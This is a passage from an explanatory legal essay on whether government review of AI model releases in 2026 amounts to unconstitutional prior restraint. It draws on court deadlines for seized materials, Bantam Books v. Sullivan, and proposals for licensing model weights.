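The Supreme Court has indicated how quick the process must be. In 1971 it allowed customs officers who seized allegedly obscene imports 14 days to start a court case, and the trial court 60 days to decide it. A 30-day review of an AI model might fit within limits like these, but a year-long one would not.

The White House's informal control over AI releases in 2026 compares badly with either column of the table. The blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that, before the June order, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied. The June order's review framework is voluntary, but the administration had not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026) could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*). Heath (2026) objects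 in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid accountability in court.

A system of review can be unconstitutional even if officials call it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its notices, and police officers visited the distributor to ask what he had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials pressed it to hold back a model, but it would first have to persuade the court that the model was speech.

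Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. Mark and Scher likewise advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. Clear standards, deadlines and quick appeals would make a permit system fairer either way, and would make it harder for officials to punish a developer for its politics. Requiring the government to prove that a model is dangerous would be a much bigger change, because current tests often cannot show whether it is.
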